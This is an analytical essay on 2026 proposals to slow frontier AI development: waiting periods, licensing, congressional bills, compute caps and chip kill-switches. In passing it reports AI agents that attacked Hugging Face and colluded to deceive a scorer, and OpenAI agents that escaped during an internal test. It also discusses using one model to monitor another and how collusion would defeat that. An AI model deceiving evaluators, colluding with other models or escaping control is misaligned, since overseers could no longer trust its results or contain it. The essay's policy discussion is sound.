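Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments, since some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The second and third steps depend on the evaluators, because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it.

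In November Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it too. The government could block a release or a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

The newest idea is a waiting period during which a company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later models. The period would last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors without any human understanding what is happening.

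He also wants an agency to stop models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) thinks this, combined with the power to block training, comes close to requiring a licence to train. Parekh calls it the most far-reaching idea in the essay and the one that got the least attention.

Amodei proposes several checks on the agency, including a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. He adds that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that a company should remain liable for harm it causes carelessly, even if it has obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both of these additional proposals with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

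The checks might not prevent favouritism. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. If nobody can prove that a model is safe or dangerous, an official can approve a friendly company's model and reject a critic's without obviously breaking a rule. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap gives officials less discretion because chips are counted the same way whoever owns them. Amodei prefers capability levels because they reward companies for making their models safer, which a cap does not.

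Each waiting period would end automatically after two or three months, but the agency would remain until Congress repealed the law that created it, unless that law included an end date.

A more detailed design limits how much the people in charge could do. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an outside auditor a hash of each new version of a model, a short code that identifies its exact contents. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at ten days and rise to ninety, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents, take longer to appear. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early for one purpose, such as fighting a harmful model that was already loose, and a public body would then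 confirm or revoke the decision. The auditor would mostly check dates and codes, and would have little opportunity to reward or punish anyone.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun a weaker version. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shortfall from the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic can lengthen or abandon these measures whenever it likes. The evaluators it has admitted can report what it does but cannot make it wait. Karpf observes that when Amodei called for a slower race, his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. That doesn't make him insincere, but it is a good reason to want someone else to control the timing.

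### How much time the proposals buy

According to Lifland, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, and a 14-day wait would postpone it by about four weeks. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model.

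*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. During each wait, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of results agree, but they come from the same model, so neither confirms the other.

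Nobody has measured how much a given delay reduces the risk of catastrophe. The table below assumes that the risk starts at 10 percent and that each year of safety research removes either half or a tenth of the remaining risk. These are two of the research speeds used earlier with Bostrom's model.

| Measure | Delay | Risk left if a year removes half | Risk left if a year removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
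| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 9.95% | 9.99% |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| The longer delay Amodei hopes for | 2 years | 2.5% | 8.1% |

By this measure, Anthropic's voluntary steps achieve very little, and even a legally required 60-day wait falls far short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The table covers only the time a delay adds, not its other effects. Tests during a wait might reveal that a model is dangerous, and the government could then block it. Anthropic also used its training delay to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems. But the table also assumes that all the leading companies wait.

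### OpenAI's limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. They argue that people should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to humans. The limits would rise over time, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits.

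OpenAI's plan would end a limit when the safeguards are good enough, but Parekh points out that it names no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Because the plan creates no enforcer, it cannot create a tyrannical enforcer, but it leaves companies to judge their own safeguards while racing each other. Its effect on catastrophe risk depends entirely on where they set the limits.

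OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate but may miss the abilities that make a model dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous because of how they pursued a goal together, and training can make a model better at this without making it better at predicting text.

Downes's criticism is a little harsh, since OpenAI did pause the training of its most capable models in September. But the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI can resume training when it chooses.

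### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress would give the decision to the government. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and have it set up tests for advanced AI.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
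- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

The regulator would belong to a department whose head the president can fire at will, so a president could press it to approve a loyal company's models and hold up everyone else's. Congress and the courts could object, but AI may advance faster than either can respond. State governments would provide another check. In July the original FRONTIER Act aimed to set uniform national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so if a president made the federal regulator favour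 one company, California could still hold that company to the state's standards.

The bills differ greatly in how much catastrophe risk they could remove. Requiring a licence to release a model would not, by itself, prevent a model from escaping during an internal test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The SAFE AI Act addresses this better because its evaluators would already be inside the company. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, more than halfway through the three years in which Paul Christiano sees a nearly even chance of an AI takeover.

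Democrats will control both houses from January, but the president has to sign any law. Companies are also trying to shape what Congress passes. Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill to lawmakers before it leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Amodei's November outline is considerably tougher than that draft.

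### Plans that start from concentrated power

Other writers start from the fear of tyranny and look for safety measures that don't make it more likely. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, divides policies into those that increase control over AI and those that spread it more widely. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) is wary of anything that reduces competition between AI providers or reserves advanced AI for a favoured few. He accepts safety restrictions if they are narrow and address specific, measurable risks.

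For example, he thinks AI will help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because it can find and fix bugs cheaply and give a small hospital the round-the-clock protection that only large companies can afford now. He would therefore put at least as much effort into spreading these tools as into blocking attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he would let companies stop their models from answering dangerous questions, mainly to gain time for better vaccines, early detection of viruses, and checks on orders for DNA.

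Barak relies on human oversight to prevent a seizure of power. He would give legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI for checking what the government does. An AI auditor could read far more documents than a human auditor, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards, so a government could safely show it more secrets. He does not want AI systems to leak secrets or refuse orders on their own judgement, even for good causes, because they would often know too little about the situation and because nobody elected them.

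All this depends on AI systems not conspiring with one another. Barak believes current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or misunderstand it but do not secretly pursue unrelated aims. If so, a company can use one model to monitor another. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, because the agents were trying to pass their assigned test. But they also worked together to deceive the scorer, which is close to the collusion that would make AI monitors useless.

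Barak's demand that risks be measurable also has a drawback. He expects warning signs to appear before models begin to scheme, but if the first clear measurement comes from a disaster, a government that waited for it will have made an irreversible choice.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also wants to make people safer without a central protector. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air to stop epidemics, more secure software, and systems that let large groups correct false claims. He argued that places that are easy to defend can support freer government, and gave Switzerland as an example. An invader who has to fight for every valley gains little, and people who can protect themselves have less need to obey a strong ruler.

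In a January 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin accepted that better defences might not arrive in time if superintelligence was only a few years away. He would first make people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that was not enough, he would have industrial AI chips built to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. Withholding permission could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, the cut would offset about two to four years of algorithmic progress.

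The permission would apply to every chip or to none. Nobody could use it to cut off one country's hospitals or spare one favoured company, which removes much of the danger of a remote switch. A single body could still threaten to stop everyone's chips to get its way, but doing so would also harm its own supporters. The larger difficulty is that manufacturers would need time to build the mechanism into new chips, and the chips already in data centres don't have it.

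### Too weak, or a first step to control

Many critics think the moderate measures would barely reduce the danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50, and says the November essay amounts to slowing down to 85. He thinks the driver needs to stop. Even if critical capabilities were six more generations of models away, a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only twelve weeks.

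Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that this would require slowing down for many years, which the United States cannot do alone because its lead over China is far shorter. Much of this dispute is about how hard alignment is. If alignment needs one more year of careful work, a domestic speed limit with a much longer wait could be enough. If it needs ten, only an international agreement would be enough, and a domestic law could at best prepare for one.

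Modest early measures could work quite well as preparation for a treaty. Evaluators who learn to check a slowdown at one company would know how to check compliance with a treaty, and Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day experiment partly as practice. The White House has also taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But politicians might treat a weak law as sufficient and do nothing further. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft bill would lead to this by using up a moment when Congress was willing to act.

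People who fear tyranny have the opposite complaint, that each moderate measure makes the next one easier. Most of the proposals do lean toward stricter rules over time. Amodei's agency could lengthen the waiting period, and annawang expects the number of days to rise. But the rules apply to a handful of companies, and enforcing them doesn't require searching private homes or foreign data centres. For the rules to support a world tyranny, governments would have to extend them to everyone, and one government would have to subdue the others.

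The more immediate danger is a domestic coup. If companies or officials withhold the strongest models from the public while insiders keep using them, those insiders gain exclusive access that makes a coup easier. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, which reduces misuse but widens the gap between insiders' access and everyone else's. A waiting period widens that gap less because it also restricts what a company's own researchers can do. Legislators could reduce the danger further by giving courts, Congress and outside evaluators access to any model that the executive branch uses.

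The president would have this power even without a law. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licences as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, and the White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. An informal understanding between a president and a few chief executives does not require the government to give reasons that a court can examine, but a statute could.

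Both complaints can be true of the same law. A regulator that starts work too late to prevent a catastrophe could still be around for a future president to use. Suppose a 60-day wait lowers catastrophe risk by only 0.4 percentage points, the lower result in the table above. If it raises tyranny risk by 0.1 points, the break-even ratio is 0.25, and almost everyone who thinks catastrophe is at least as bad as tyranny should accept the wait. If it raises tyranny risk by 2 points, the ratio is 5, and many of those people should not accept it.

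Giving a power an end date is the simplest way to keep the added risk small, because officials then have to persuade a new Congress that they still need it. Congress set an end date for Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 2001. The section let investigators demand business records, and the government used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress renewed it several times, narrowed it in 2015 after Edward Snowden revealed the phone programme, and let it lapse in 2020.
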